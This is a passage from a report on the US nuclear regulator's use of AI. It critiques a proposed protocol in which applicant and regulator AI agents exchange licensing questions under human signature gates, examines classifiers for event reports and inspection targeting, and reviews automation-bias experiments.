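Validation also requires enough qualified staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior executives and subject matter experts, and had added 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). The NRC counted 357 departures and 72 hires in the first nine months of the fiscal year. Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), lists advanced reactor licensing among the areas needing the NRC's prompt attention, partly to ensure that it has enough knowledgeable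 staff for reviews.

One stated purpose of the NRC's SimplifAI tool is to preserve institutional knowledge as staff leave. It can do that for knowledge that someone wrote down, but other knowledge, such as why a branch chief distrusted a certain vendor's pump tests in 2009, may not be recorded in any document.

The NRC's inspector general, who provides an outside check on the agency, counts planning for AI and assessing its impact among the agency's main management challenges. The White House budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut the inspector general's funds by 24.2 percent and the NRC's workforce by 7 percent, FedScoop reported in May.

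## AI agents that exchange questions and answers between applicant and regulator

With the tools described so far, an NRC reviewer may use AI to draft a request for additional information (RAI), and a company engineer may use AI to draft the reply, but managers on each side still handle both documents. In June 2026 a team from Argonne and Idaho National Laboratories proposed letting AI agents exchange most of these messages directly. The team's Regulatory Context Protocol sets out which messages an agent may send, what goes on the record, and when an agent must stop and wait for a person.

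A month earlier, *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) had traced slow and expensive reviews to the way applicants and the regulator exchange information. Dave manages Argonne's intelligent systems group. The Energy Department funds the work through a programme presented in *DOE:NE Regulatory Framework Modernization* by Grabaskas and Renevitz (2026), who are both on the protocol's team. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing* describes agents that represent both the nuclear facility and the regulator. Its *Modernizing nuclear licensing to expedite advanced reactor deployment* calls the idea a "digital express lane" for the future.

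### The shared record and the signature gate

The protocol has four design requirements:

1. **Information sovereignty.** Neither side's agent can search the other side's files. Information crosses only in a message that the sender has signed.
2. **A verifiable shared record.** Every message between the two sides goes into a record that nobody can silently alter, with its sender, recipient and time.
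3. **Grounding.** Every binding statement that an agent writes must trace back to a source, such as a regulation or a controlled engineering document. If the agent has no source, a person has to write the statement.
4. **Human oversight.** Agents may propose and draft, but only people may commit a binding act. Authorised reviewers can watch the whole record as it grows and intervene at any point.

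The shared record would sit on a neutral host computer that routes the messages but never receives either side's private files. Under the protocol this record is the docket, so it carries the NRC's docket number. Each entry has a digital signature, which shows who sent it, and a hash, a short code computed from the content. If someone later changes even one digit of an answer, the hash no longer matches. Wrong answers are protected in the same way, and the designers point out that a hallucination becomes permanent once it is signed.

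Agents can send only fixed types of message. An informal question uses an information request and an information response. A formal document uses a submission and a receipt, and a formal RAI uses a notification, the questions and a response. The difference between an informal question and an RAI matters legally. Under the NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), the agency may deny an application if the company misses the deadline for answering an RAI, but an informal question has no such deadline.

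An agent's task begins as "submitted" and becomes "working". It may pause at "input-required" while the agent waits for the other side. Routine tasks then go straight to "completed", but a task that would bind either side must first enter "auth-required". The agent summarises the proposed act, and the task cannot complete until an authorised person signs. If that person refuses, the task ends as "failed" and the reason is recorded.

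| Act | Needs a human signature? |
|---|---|
| Format check, cross-reference or document search | No |
| Informal question from the NRC's agent | No |
| Informal answer from the company's agent | No, unless it submits proprietary design data |
| Formal RAI | Yes |
| Submission of an application to the docket | Yes |
| Release of the safety evaluation | Yes |

### Two mock exchanges

The team built agents for the applicant and the regulator and gave them a mock application to use PRO-AID, Argonne's fault-detection software, on the sodium purification system of a test loop at the laboratory. PRO-AID compares sensor readings with a physical model and raises an alarm when a component starts to fail.

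The NRC's agent first asked for the alarm settings. The company's agent answered that the false alarm and missed detection probabilities were both 1 percent, and that the software used a moving window of 100 readings, taken one per second. It said this would keep false alarms below one a day, and cited Regulatory Guide 1.174 on defence in depth. The NRC's agent then asked how quickly the software would detect real faults and whether anyone had tested the settings. The company's agent replied that a fouled filter would take about five minutes to detect and a failing pump about two, and that 10,000 simulated runs had produced a false alarm rate of 0.8 percent and a missed detection rate of 0.6 percent. The matter was then recorded as resolved. The two rounds took less than two minutes and required no human approval, whereas the team says a formal RAI cycle takes 60 to 90 days.

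The NRC's agent should have followed up on the first answer, however. If the software makes one decision per 100-second window, it makes 864 a day, and a 1 percent false alarm rate gives about nine false alarms a day. The applicant might have an explanation, such as a rule that ignores isolated alarms, but the agent didn't ask for one. It also accepted the citation of Regulatory Guide 1.174, which deals with changes at light-water reactors and sets no standard for a fault detector on a sodium loop. Because the guide is a real document, a check that only looks for a source would accept it too.

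The second exchange began with a question about how the applicant had verified and validated the software. The applicant's agent replied that the design documents were being revised and that validation reports were available on request. When the NRC's agent asked for the results, the applicant's agent replied that the formal test reports were incomplete and that the preliminary results had not been independently reviewed. The NRC's agent then drafted a formal RAI asking for the specification, the validation reports and an uncertainty analysis. The task stopped there for an NRC reviewer to confirm the technical content and the regulatory basis. The demonstration ended at this point because people would have to do the engineering work needed to answer the RAI.

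This exchange is better evidence for the protocol. The agent found a real gap after five searches of its regulatory library, and its log records every search. A careful reviewer would still want to ask whether the applicant has informal validation reports, because it first offered validation reports and then said the formal ones were unfinished. The draft RAI doesn't include that question. It is also unclear when the gate applies. Both of the applicant's answers are labelled "proprietary", but the transcript shows a human checkpoint only for the RAI. The team may not have counted the answers as design data, in which case someone would have to define what counts as design data.

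The same team also built both sides' agents on the same basic structure, so they are more likely to make the same errors. The team acknowledges that a single demonstration is not a comprehensive evaluation.

### What 95 percent of the documents have in common

The team's case for informal exchange rests partly on a study of past reviews. In September 2025 it collected 1,236 documents from the NRC's files on advanced reactors, including those of NuScale, Holtec, X-energy and Kairos. It used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to label each document by type, technical subject, risk significance and any "blocking issue". Structural engineering came up in 647 documents, thermal-hydraulics (the behaviour of heat and coolant) in 606, and probabilistic risk assessment in 346. Responses to RAIs made up 69 percent of the collection. The model labelled 95 percent of the documents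 as having no blocking issue, and the team treats these documents as the opportunity for automation.

That figure depends on how a language model read the documents. The model could also create new categories of blocking issues as it worked, and near-duplicates were merged from time to time. In describing its method, the team does not mention comparing the model's labels with engineers' labels, though a few hundred hand-labelled documents would be enough for a rough check.

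The choice of documents is a bigger problem. A company responds to an RAI only once it can answer, and even if the answer took five months of new analysis, the response may read as if nothing had blocked it. A collection made up mostly of responses will therefore contain few blocked questions, however long the questions held up the reviews.

"Blocking" also has a narrow meaning in the study. The examples, "Awaiting NRC Guidance" and "Awaiting Vendor Data", are reasons an exchange cannot proceed for now, and they don't indicate how much the answer matters to safety. The NRC says its RAIs to NuScale are meant to get the information needed to resolve safety or environmental issues that the application doesn't adequately address. Under its RAI instruction, reviewers ask whether the missing information prevents them from reaching a safety finding. By that test, every proper RAI blocks a safety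 finding until the company answers it.

Some questions are minor, and the same NRC instruction has a short form for them, the request for confirmation of information. It covers simple facts that staff have already seen, for example during an audit, and the company can usually answer yes or no. The protocol's designers say that these requests would fit their informal channel, and this is its most convincing use. The NRC would learn more from a count of past RAIs that could have used the short form than from the 95 percent figure. The team's own cost model suggests that the number is limited, since it classes only 12 percent of RAIs as routine and 64 percent as complex or novel.

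### From $89 million to $28 million

The model estimates the cost of answering the RAIs in one large design review. It assumes 4,000 RAIs and a labour cost of $250 an hour, a rounded average of the NRC's hourly fee of $318 and an estimated $200 for the applicant. The last three columns show the share of labour the team expects agents to displace under the protocol in cautious, middle and optimistic scenarios.

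| Type of RAI | Share of RAIs | Hours each | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12% | 2 | 70% | 95% | 98% |
| Standard | 24% | 12 | 63% | 85% | 92% |
| Complex | 57% | 120 | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Novel | 7% | 240 | 40% | 55% | 65% |

The weighted average is about 89 hours per RAI, so the cost without AI is

4,000 RAIs × 89 hours × $250 = $89 million

With agents, the cost of each type is

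cost = hours × (1 − share displaced) × $250 + computing

The 2,280 complex RAIs account for most of the cost, at $68.4 million without AI. If agents displace 72 percent of that labour, $19.2 million remains, and computing adds about half a million. Across all four types, the middle scenario costs $28 million, a saving of 68 percent. The cautious scenario costs $44 million and the optimistic one $21 million, which gives the advertised savings range of 50 to 77 percent.

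The savings are therefore little more than a weighted average of the percentages in the table. The team describes those percentages as its own estimates, calibrated against published research on AI in consulting, programming and other office work. Nobody has measured how many hours an agent saves on a complex RAI after subtracting the time an engineer spends checking its work.

If each side has its own agents but people still pass documents between them, the modelled cost in the middle scenario is $64 million, or $36 million more than with the protocol. The team calls this gap structural, because the protocol removes the handling of documents between organisations. But the gap also reflects an assumption that agents displace more labour under the protocol, for example 72 percent on complex RAIs compared with 40 percent without it. The gap shrinks to about $8 million if both arrangements use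 the lower percentages, and to about $15 million if both use the higher ones. Most of it therefore depends on the designers' plausible argument that agents can do more when they receive structured data from the other side.

Dave's slides compare the same $28 million and 15 months with a much larger baseline, the $500 million and seven years given for NuScale, the first small modular reactor design that the NRC reviewed. That would be a cost saving of 94 percent, although the slides' conclusions return to "up to 77%". NuScale's *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (Bergman, 2021) says that developing the application and getting it through review cost more than half a billion dollars. Much of that work would remain even if agents answered every RAI, so the $28 million should be compared with the $89 million instead. Bergman also reports that the review took 41 months from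 docketing, so the seven years must include more than the review.

Some of the model's inputs are hard to trace. The team cites the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) for its 4,000 RAIs and for a cross-check of the hourly rate based on 2 million hours of labour. The NRC's report contains neither figure. Bergman's letter gives two million as a number of pages, and puts the review at over a quarter of a million hours.

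The NRC report also gives a different explanation for the slow review. NuScale applied before it had finished testing some new safety features. Tests of its emergency cooling valves led to design changes during the review, and staff then had to examine the new analyses. The NRC proposed 30 days for answering RAIs. NuScale asked for 60 and met the 60-day limit about 70 percent of the time for the main application. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest technical issues. A faster channel would have saved some of the waiting, but an agent could not have supplied results from tests that had not yet been run.

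### The unasked question

One of those hard issues involved boron, which operators dissolve in reactor water because it absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction. When the water boils during an accident, the boron stays behind. The steam condenses into nearly boron-free water, which in NuScale's design can collect in the space around the core. If that water flows into the core, the chain reaction may restart and could damage the fuel.

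The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside panel that advises the NRC, pursued this problem in 2020, late in the review. Its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) explains that members had gone beyond the usual chapter-by-chapter reading to examine subjects that ran through several chapters. Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* reports that in June the panel said it could not yet reach a final conclusion on the design's safety. NuScale changed the design and amended its application. In July the panel supported approval but noted that the risk assessment still left out the relevant accident sequences. NRC staff thought an update unnecessary because they expected no core damage from these events, and the panel did not completely agree.

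The NRC had already sent NuScale a follow-up RAI about boron-diluted water reaching the core, after finding an earlier answer inadequate. A person checking the docket for activity on the subject would therefore have found plenty of questions and answers, but it took a review across chapters to show how much remained unresolved.

Agents could easily repeat this pattern. In the team's pilot, a liaison agent routes incoming work to specialist agents for subjects such as neutronics and thermal-hydraulics, but boron dilution involves both. The NRC found a similar weakness among its human reviewers, who worked in separate branches and did not always know how much their part mattered to the whole design. The protocol's designers expect each agent's identity record, which lists its expertise, to help identify issues that cross disciplines. The record would help route such an issue once someone had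 recognised it.

To address concerns about oversight, the designers let authorised reviewers read every message as it arrives and intervene. The NRC can also keep a log of its own agent's searches. A reviewer who sees five searches, none of them about how the water moves after an accident, may notice the omission. But the reviewer needs an independent idea of what the agent should have searched for, and won't get that from watching the messages alone, particularly if thousands of exchanges close as "resolved".

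### What the signer has read

A valid signature on an RAI shows that someone with the reviewer's digital key approved that exact text. The signer may have read the whole exchange or only the summary that the agent writes at the checkpoint. For the second mock exchange, that summary might say "the applicant has not supplied adequate validation documents", which is accurate but leaves out the earlier offer of validation reports, the detail most likely to make a reviewer suspicious. A later section describes experiments to measure how often experts approve such material without looking further.

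The NRC's present procedure gives the approver more information. Reviewers normally draft the safety evaluation first, leaving "holes" where they lack information, and they base the RAIs on these holes. Under the NRC instruction, the branch chief should review this draft when approving the questions. An agency could attach the same kind of draft to an agent's checkpoint. But if an agent also wrote the draft, a subject it had missed would not appear as a hole.

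No human signs informal answers unless they disclose proprietary design data. Under the current instruction, a company sends correspondence about a licence amendment under oath or affirmation. In the first mock exchange, an agent signed the statement about false alarms. The designers don't treat such a statement as a binding act, but it has much the same effect when an NRC reviewer relies on it in a safety evaluation. The company would still be responsible for a false answer, but no named engineer would have vouched for it.

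The model also leaves people little time to read some questions. In the middle scenario, the company and the regulator together spend six minutes of human work on a routine RAI and about 34 hours on a complex one. The projected total of 15 months, including six months before the application, assumes that reviewers clear 12.5 complex drafts and three novel ones a day. The team says this schedule would meet the 18-month target under any of its assumptions about AI capability, but reading speed is a separate assumption. If careful reading halved the pace, the team's equations would give almost 20 months, and managers trying to meet the target would have a reason to ask for quicker signatures.

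## AI in inspection, significance ratings and enforcement

Errors in AI tools are harder to notice in inspection than in licensing. A company that has applied for a licence will ask when to expect an answer. But when an inspector overlooks a faulty pump, nobody points it out, because the company may not know about the fault and the public almost certainly doesn't. So far, though, the NRC has done less with AI in inspection than in licensing.

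The NRC has inspected operating plants under the Reactor Oversight Process since April 2000. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) writes that people saw the previous system as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency. King heads the agency's staff, and his paper led to the largest changes to the process since it began.

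### From an observation to a colour

A finding starts with something an inspector notices, such as a breaker in the wrong position. It counts as a performance deficiency if the company failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If staff decide the deficiency is more than minor, it becomes an inspection finding and gets a colour. Otherwise they stop there, though the company must still correct any violation. The current guidance for these steps took effect on 18 May 2026, according to *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

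Where a risk model applies, the colour depends on how much the deficiency raised the plant's core damage frequency (CDF):

| Colour | ΔCDF per reactor per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | below 1 in a million | The company fixes the problem and normal inspection continues |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection examines the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader extra inspection, with more senior attention |
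| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | The most extensive inspection, and possibly orders |

The thresholds for large early releases are ten times lower. For subjects that risk models cover poorly, such as emergency planning, staff use decision charts.

Most findings are green after a series of screening questions. If the questions don't settle the rating, a risk analyst does a detailed evaluation, and a panel reviews any result that looks white or worse. The company then receives a preliminary rating and can reply in writing or at a regulatory conference. Since May, NRC staff can first hold a "choice call", in which a company with nothing to add can ask for the final rating immediately.

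The NRC's Enforcement Policy deals with violations, which are breaches of a legal requirement. Not every finding involves a violation, because a company can fall short of its own standard without breaking a rule. When one does, the NRC's response normally depends on the finding's colour. A violation behind a green finding usually becomes a "non-cited violation", which the NRC records without a formal notice as long as the company puts the problem into its corrective action programme. A finding rated white or higher usually leads to a notice of violation, but rarely to a fine.

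The NRC uses another track for violations that are wilful, have actual safety consequences or hinder its oversight. It assigns these a severity level from I, the most serious, to IV, and may impose fines. Under NRC rules, the records that a company keeps for the agency must be complete and accurate, so an AI-written record that misstated a test result could be handled on this track.

### Fewer hours and a higher bar

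King's staff proposed cutting annual inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38 percent, from 2,018 hours to 1,245. Engineering inspections, which look for hidden design flaws, would fall from 280 hours a year to 175. The Commission approved the plan in March 2026, along with cutting security inspection by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Two resident inspectors will stay at each plant.

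The case for the cuts is that plants have improved. Events that brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, and emergency shutdowns by about half. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7 percent. King's paper also lists drawbacks, including that "some latent issues may be missed" without large teams and deep examination of the design.

The Commission also raised the threshold for a finding. Under the new criteria, a deficiency is more than minor only if it had some actual impact, such as leaving safety equipment inoperable. The change addresses a real problem, because NRC regions had recorded very different numbers of green findings for years. But it also affects early warnings, such as the earlier valve that has slowed to eleven seconds against a limit of twelve. Even if poor maintenance caused the delay, the valve still works, so the deficiency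 is minor and will normally not appear in a public inspection report. King expects fewer green findings in those reports, and at least one official formally disagreed with the screening change.

With fewer hours, inspectors have more reason to rely on an AI tool to decide where to look, and there will be fewer recorded small problems to train the tool on.

### Where AI comes in

King's paper mentions only one use of AI, and it was desk work. Staff reviewing the full set of inspection procedures used AI to find overlaps and opportunities to consolidate. The paper doesn't say that AI chose what to cut.

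Most uses of AI in inspection are still planned. Flanders lists inspection preparation among the NRC's uses of generative AI, and inspection planning among the tools to pilot and expand. The same plan lists enforcement and investigations as functions where AI could add value, but describes no tools for them. The NRC inventory has no entry specific to inspection, though it describes the agency's chatbot as a tool for oversight as well as licensing. The plan may soon be out of date. *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in September that a new strategy would appear in the coming months.

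Preparing for inspections is a natural use of AI. Before a visit, an inspector reads the plant's recent problem reports, earlier findings and the risk ranking of its equipment, then picks perhaps a dozen items to examine. A language model could read far more of this material than the inspector has time for. It would also influence which items the inspector examines, and an item it leaves out gets no inspection and so produces no finding.

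Drafting inspection reports is the other obvious use for AI. In the ADVANCE Act, Congress asked the NRC to consider using templates more to document inspection results, and a model can fill in a template from an inspector's notes within seconds. As in a safety evaluation, a standard phrase can present the company's account as the regulator's own. For example, a report might say that inspectors observed a test when a technician only described it to them.

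NRC staff have worked longest on sorting operating experience, which consists of reports about failures and near misses. In August 2021 Carneal, Speer and colleagues presented two classifiers in *NRC Operating Experience Artificial Intelligence Workshop*. One sends reports to technical groups and was right 60 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the subject. The other matches reports to inspection procedures and was right 65 to 70 percent of the time. Those rates might be good enough for a search aid, but they would be poor for screening out reports before an inspector sees them.

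The industry's shared assistant, NIVA, became available to US plants in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The IEEE Spectrum report quoted by Slashdot found that most of the fleet is taking up AI. Inspectors may therefore now be reading plant records that a language model wrote or summarised.

Inspectors may also read records that a model has sorted. In *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, DeCosta, Anwar and colleagues tested a language model that labels a plant's condition records as safety-related or not, to support the people who now do this by hand. An inspector who samples only the records labelled safety-related will miss any safety-related record that the model mislabelled.

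### Sorting event reports

After certain failures and shutdowns, a company must send the NRC a licensee event report. NRC staff review these reports to identify those that involve human performance. In a 1994 case, an operator found the right breaker, dropped the tag meant for it, picked the tag up and pressed the trip button of a different breaker.

Homiack, in *Advancing NRC Event Analysis*, described an experimental classifier for this job at an NRC workshop in September 2025. He had 14,533 records from 1993 to 2017, of which 32 percent involved human factors. His method, naive Bayes, looks only at which words a report contains and treats each word as separate evidence:

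odds after reading = odds before × (how common word 1 is in human-performance reports ÷ how common it is in the others) × (the same ratio for word 2) × …

The odds that a report concerns human performance are 32 to 68, or 0.47, before its words are considered. If the word "briefing" were four times as common in human-performance reports as in others, its presence alone would raise the odds to 1.9, a probability of 65 percent. In Homiack's model, words such as "crew" and "briefing" count towards human performance, and "corrosion" and "lightning" count against it. An advantage over larger models is that anyone can look up why the model flagged a report.

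Homiack illustrated the result with an average year of 137 reports:

| | Involves human performance | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags it for a person to read | 43 | 71 |
| Model sets it aside | 2 | 21 |

The model catches 43 of the 45 relevant reports, a recall of 96 percent. Staff would read 114 reports instead of 137, saving 17 percent of the effort. Accuracy is a poor measure of the model's usefulness. The model sorts only 64 of the 137 reports correctly, or 47 percent, while a program that set every report aside would score 67 percent and find none of the relevant ones. Homiack accepted many false alarms in order to miss very little, which is the right choice for a safety regulator but also why the saving is small. Making the model flag fewer reports would save more effort, but it would also miss more of the relevant ones.

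Other researchers have applied similar methods to the data behind risk models. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) requires estimates of how often a shut-down reactor experiences events that could start an accident, such as a loss of cooling during refuelling. Finding these events in old reports is slow. *A knowledge-informed large language model framework* (Xian et al., 2025) describes a two-stage system and its evaluation on 10,928 events.

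The first stage searches each report for 44 patterns of key words and phrases typical of shutdown events, and a simple classifier then rejects the reports that don't fit. It removed more than 97 percent of the irrelevant ones. The second stage uses BERT, a language model that the team trained further on shutdown events. It sorts the remaining reports into four types, with an average accuracy of 95.1 percent.

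The error that matters most for a risk estimate is a true shutdown event that the first stage discards, because that report never reaches the second stage. Neither percentage measures this error. If the first stage kept 95 percent of the true events and the second labelled 95 percent of those correctly, about 90 percent of the true events would end up in the right count. An average can also hide a poor result on a rare type of event, and the rare types are often the interesting ones in nuclear safety. A follow-up paper, *Failure Event Mining With Fine-Tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Sohag and colleagues, 2026), moves on from sorting reports to extracting the causes of failures from them.

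Naive Bayes is decades old and BERT dates from 2018, so a 2026 language model would probably misread fewer reports. It would still need the same test, in which people read a sample of the reports it set aside. The test would also need repeating as reports change. Homiack's records end in 2017, when people wrote every report, and a classifier that relies on words such as "crew" and "briefing" may do worse once AI assistants at plants start drafting reports.

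### Three missed events

The following case is invented. A company leaves a backup cooling pump unable to start for three months. The pump matters only if the plant loses its normal supply of cooling water, so the rating depends on how often that happens. The analyst takes the frequency from event reports across the industry, which a classifier has sorted. It found six such events in 200 reactor-years. Without the pump, each event carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage. Then

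ΔCDF = (6 ÷ 200) × (1 ÷ 10,000) × (3 ÷ 12) = 0.75 in a million

and the finding is green. But the classifier missed three events. With all nine,

ΔCDF = (9 ÷ 200) × (1 ÷ 10,000) × (3 ÷ 12) = 1.1 in a million

and the finding is white. The pump and the company's conduct are the same in both cases, and the analyst did the arithmetic correctly both times.

A sceptic could reply that six events are too few for a precise estimate anyway. That is true. A 90 percent confidence interval around six events runs from about 2.6 to 11.8, which gives a ΔCDF between 0.33 and 1.5 in a million, so luck alone could move the finding across the line. But an analyst can calculate that uncertainty and report it, and it runs in both directions. The classifier's error runs in one direction. If staff read only the reports that the classifier flags, they remove its false alarms and leave its misses, so the count can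 only come out too low:

events counted = true events × recall

The same formula also gives the correction, which is to divide by recall. Recall here is six out of nine, or two thirds, and six divided by two thirds is nine. To estimate recall, somebody has to read a sample of the rejected reports.

The invented classifier is also much worse than Homiack's, which had a recall of 96 percent. At that recall, a classifier would find 8.6 of the nine events on average, and the finding would still be white. It would change a rating only when the result was very close to the threshold between two ratings. But the NRC's risk models and the companies' own models both draw on the industry's event record, so an event missing from it slightly lowers many estimates at once. The two sides' calculations will still agree with each other.

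### Who bears each error

If the NRC rates a finding too high, the company has to prepare for an extra inspection, its engineers spend weeks investigating the cause, and its investors may ask questions. The company also has what it needs to object, since the NRC explains its reasons in a letter, the company employs its own risk analysts, and it can still appeal the rating through the NRC's process after the conference.

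In the invented case, the company's analysts would search the nine events for any that shouldn't count. Perhaps two happened at plants with a different cooling system. If the NRC agreed to drop them, seven would remain, ΔCDF would be 0.88 in a million, and the finding would be green again. That may well be correct, but nobody with the same time and money is looking for a tenth event, so the checking will mostly lower ratings.

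If the NRC rates a finding too low, or never makes one, the people who live near the plant bear the extra risk, and they receive no letter about it. Event reports are public, so a determined outsider could recount them, but would need a reason to suspect the count was wrong. The company has no reason to ask for a worse rating, though a good company will fix the pump properly whatever colour the finding is given.

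When NRC staff disagree about screening a deficiency, the new guidance requires a review board to decide how to proceed, and Morgan Lewis notes that a headquarters director must approve any departure from the guidance. This should make ratings more consistent. It also means that an inspector needs other people's agreement to treat a technically minor problem as a warning sign, but not to accept the screening result.

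### When inspections follow past findings

A tool that helps choose what to inspect will probably learn from earlier findings, which depend on where inspectors looked. Suppose, in another invented case, that inspectors spend 100 hours a year on fire doors and 100 on flood barriers, and that each subject yields an average of one finding per 20 hours. One year, by chance, they make six findings on doors and four on barriers. The tool divides the next year's 200 hours in the same proportion, 120 to 80. Inspectors should then expect six and four again, so fire doors will seem to be the bigger problem although both subjects yield findings at the same rate. A tool that gave an even larger share to the subject with more findings would eventually leave flood barriers with hardly any hours and no findings.

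Dividing by hours fixes this simple version, since six findings in 120 hours is the same rate as four in 80. When King's staff chose which inspections to cut, they considered findings per hour, total findings, the safety significance of each area and the risk of not inspecting it. They noted that inspections have value even without findings, but low yield still counted against a procedure. Staff proposed ending the regular team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, partly because the team had made none of the 12 white findings under that procedure in ten years. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, the Commission kept the inspection but reduced it from four inspectors every two years to two every three years.

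AI can distort the hourly rate as well. If the tool briefs inspectors on the usual defects in fire doors, they will find more of those defects per hour, and fire doors will look worse than flood barriers for that reason alone. The tool's success rate would also be misleading. If 30 percent of its suggestions led to findings, that figure would leave out any defects in the items it didn't suggest, because nobody inspected those items.

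The NRC's record shows that findings depend strongly on inspection. Green findings reached a low in 2020 and rose over the next four years, which King attributes to the pandemic's effect on inspections and the recovery from it. A model trained on those years without that information would learn to treat the low as a sign that plants were unusually well run in 2020.

Some data are less exposed to this problem. NRC staff distinguish findings that inspectors make from "self-revealed" ones, which come to light because they affect the plant's equipment or operation. Self-revealed findings varied much less over the same period. If a targeting tool works, they should fall in the areas that get less inspection as well as in those that get more. The NRC could also choose some of its inspection samples at random. A tenth of the new programme would be about 125 hours a year at each site, which is a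 real burden after a 38 percent cut, but it would show what the tool is missing. The staff could report the result in their review of the new programme, due by December 2028.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, automated output drove enforcement, using simple arithmetic and no machine learning. Between 2015 and 2019, the government's welfare agency took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared that average with what they had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost the job and truthfully claimed benefits in the second half, would appear to have hidden 1,000 dollars a fortnight. Unless people could disprove the average, often with payslips that were years old, the agency could demand that they repay benefits.

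In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not valid. By then it had raised about 1.76 billion dollars in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the averaging before the scheme began. Members of an appeals tribunal had also rejected such debts from 2017. The agency accepted those decisions for the people concerned but kept using the method for everyone else.

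This last feature carries over most directly to nuclear oversight. If a company shows at a conference that a classifier miscounted events, the NRC can correct that company's rating and close the case, but the same miscount stays in every other rating that used it. The use of an average in place of particular facts carries over in part. A risk analyst has good reason to use an industry-wide frequency to estimate how likely an event was, without claiming that it happened. But an analyst who applies the industry's average failure rate to a pump with a bad test history makes a mistake much like Robodebt's. In both systems, officials can also mistake silence for agreement, since few companies will pay lawyers to dispute a green finding.

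Robodebt differs from NRC oversight in other ways. Robodebt sent out demands faster than staff could check them, whereas NRC officials decide each finding and a panel reviews the serious ones. No NRC tool issues ratings, and the agency is trying to record fewer findings. The companies it regulates have engineers and lawyers, while many of Robodebt's targets were poor and could not easily contest a debt.

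Another difference is that Robodebt wrongly accused people, whereas a classifier would be more likely to miss events. Each person Robodebt accused had a letter to show a lawyer, a journalist or a tribunal, and it still took about four years to stop the scheme. If a classifier left three events out of a count, nobody would receive such a letter, so the NRC would have to look for the error itself.

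## What experiments show about experts who receive machine advice

Whether NRC staff would find such an error depends partly on how people behave once a machine has given them an answer. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, first on students and pilots in simulated cockpits and later on doctors. In a typical experiment, researchers give participants an aid that is usually right, plant some errors in its advice, and count how many the participants fail to catch.

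### Errors of omission and commission

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose a tool lists eight weak points in an application but leaves out a ninth, a pump test that the manufacturer ran with colder water than the pump would handle in an accident. A reviewer who pursues the eight and never opens the test report makes an omission error. A commission error occurs when someone follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. A reviewer makes one by copying from the tool's summary that the NRC once accepted 30 hours of reliance on containment pressure, when the cited page gives eight hours.

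Other effects make these errors more likely. Complacency means that people check an aid less as it keeps proving right. A reviewer who opened every cited page in January may open only one in ten by June. Anchoring means that people's estimates stay too close to the first number they see. A reviewer who would have read a maintenance log as showing one valve fault in 10 years may settle on one in 20 years after seeing the tool's estimate of one in 25. Skill loss takes longer. After two years of asking a chatbot for precedents, a reviewer may have forgotten that older documents say "containment overpressure", and so be unable to run the manual search that would reveal what the chatbot missed.

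### Simulated cockpits

Skitka gave 80 students a simple flight task. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the monitor handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students who used it knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always correct.

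The table gives the average number of correct responses, calculated from Skitka's results.

| What the monitor did | Events | Correct with monitor | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the monitor did better overall, giving 11 more correct responses where it was right and six fewer where it failed. But this total counts every event equally. If the 12 events on which the monitor failed had counted double, the students would have done better without it. A regulator has reason to weight them that way, since a tool trained on past cases will probably fail most often on unusual designs, where a missed problem can be serious.

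The students underestimated the monitor, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. A reviewer who says they distrust chatbots may therefore still depend on one.

To find out why people follow wrong instructions, Skitka asked 61 other students to imagine being a shift supervisor at a nuclear plant. The plant's computer and its gauges gave conflicting readings on whether the reactor was overheating, and the students could see both readings and how reliable each source was. They showed no general preference for the computer, but tended to follow whichever source indicated a shutdown, especially if a mistake could release radioactivity. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and dismissing them.

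The conclusion needs some caution because the scenario was hypothetical and the students had no other tasks. If it holds for document review, a tool that displays the cited passage beside each claim should prevent many commission errors. It would do little about omissions, because the tool can't display a passage for a problem it never flagged.

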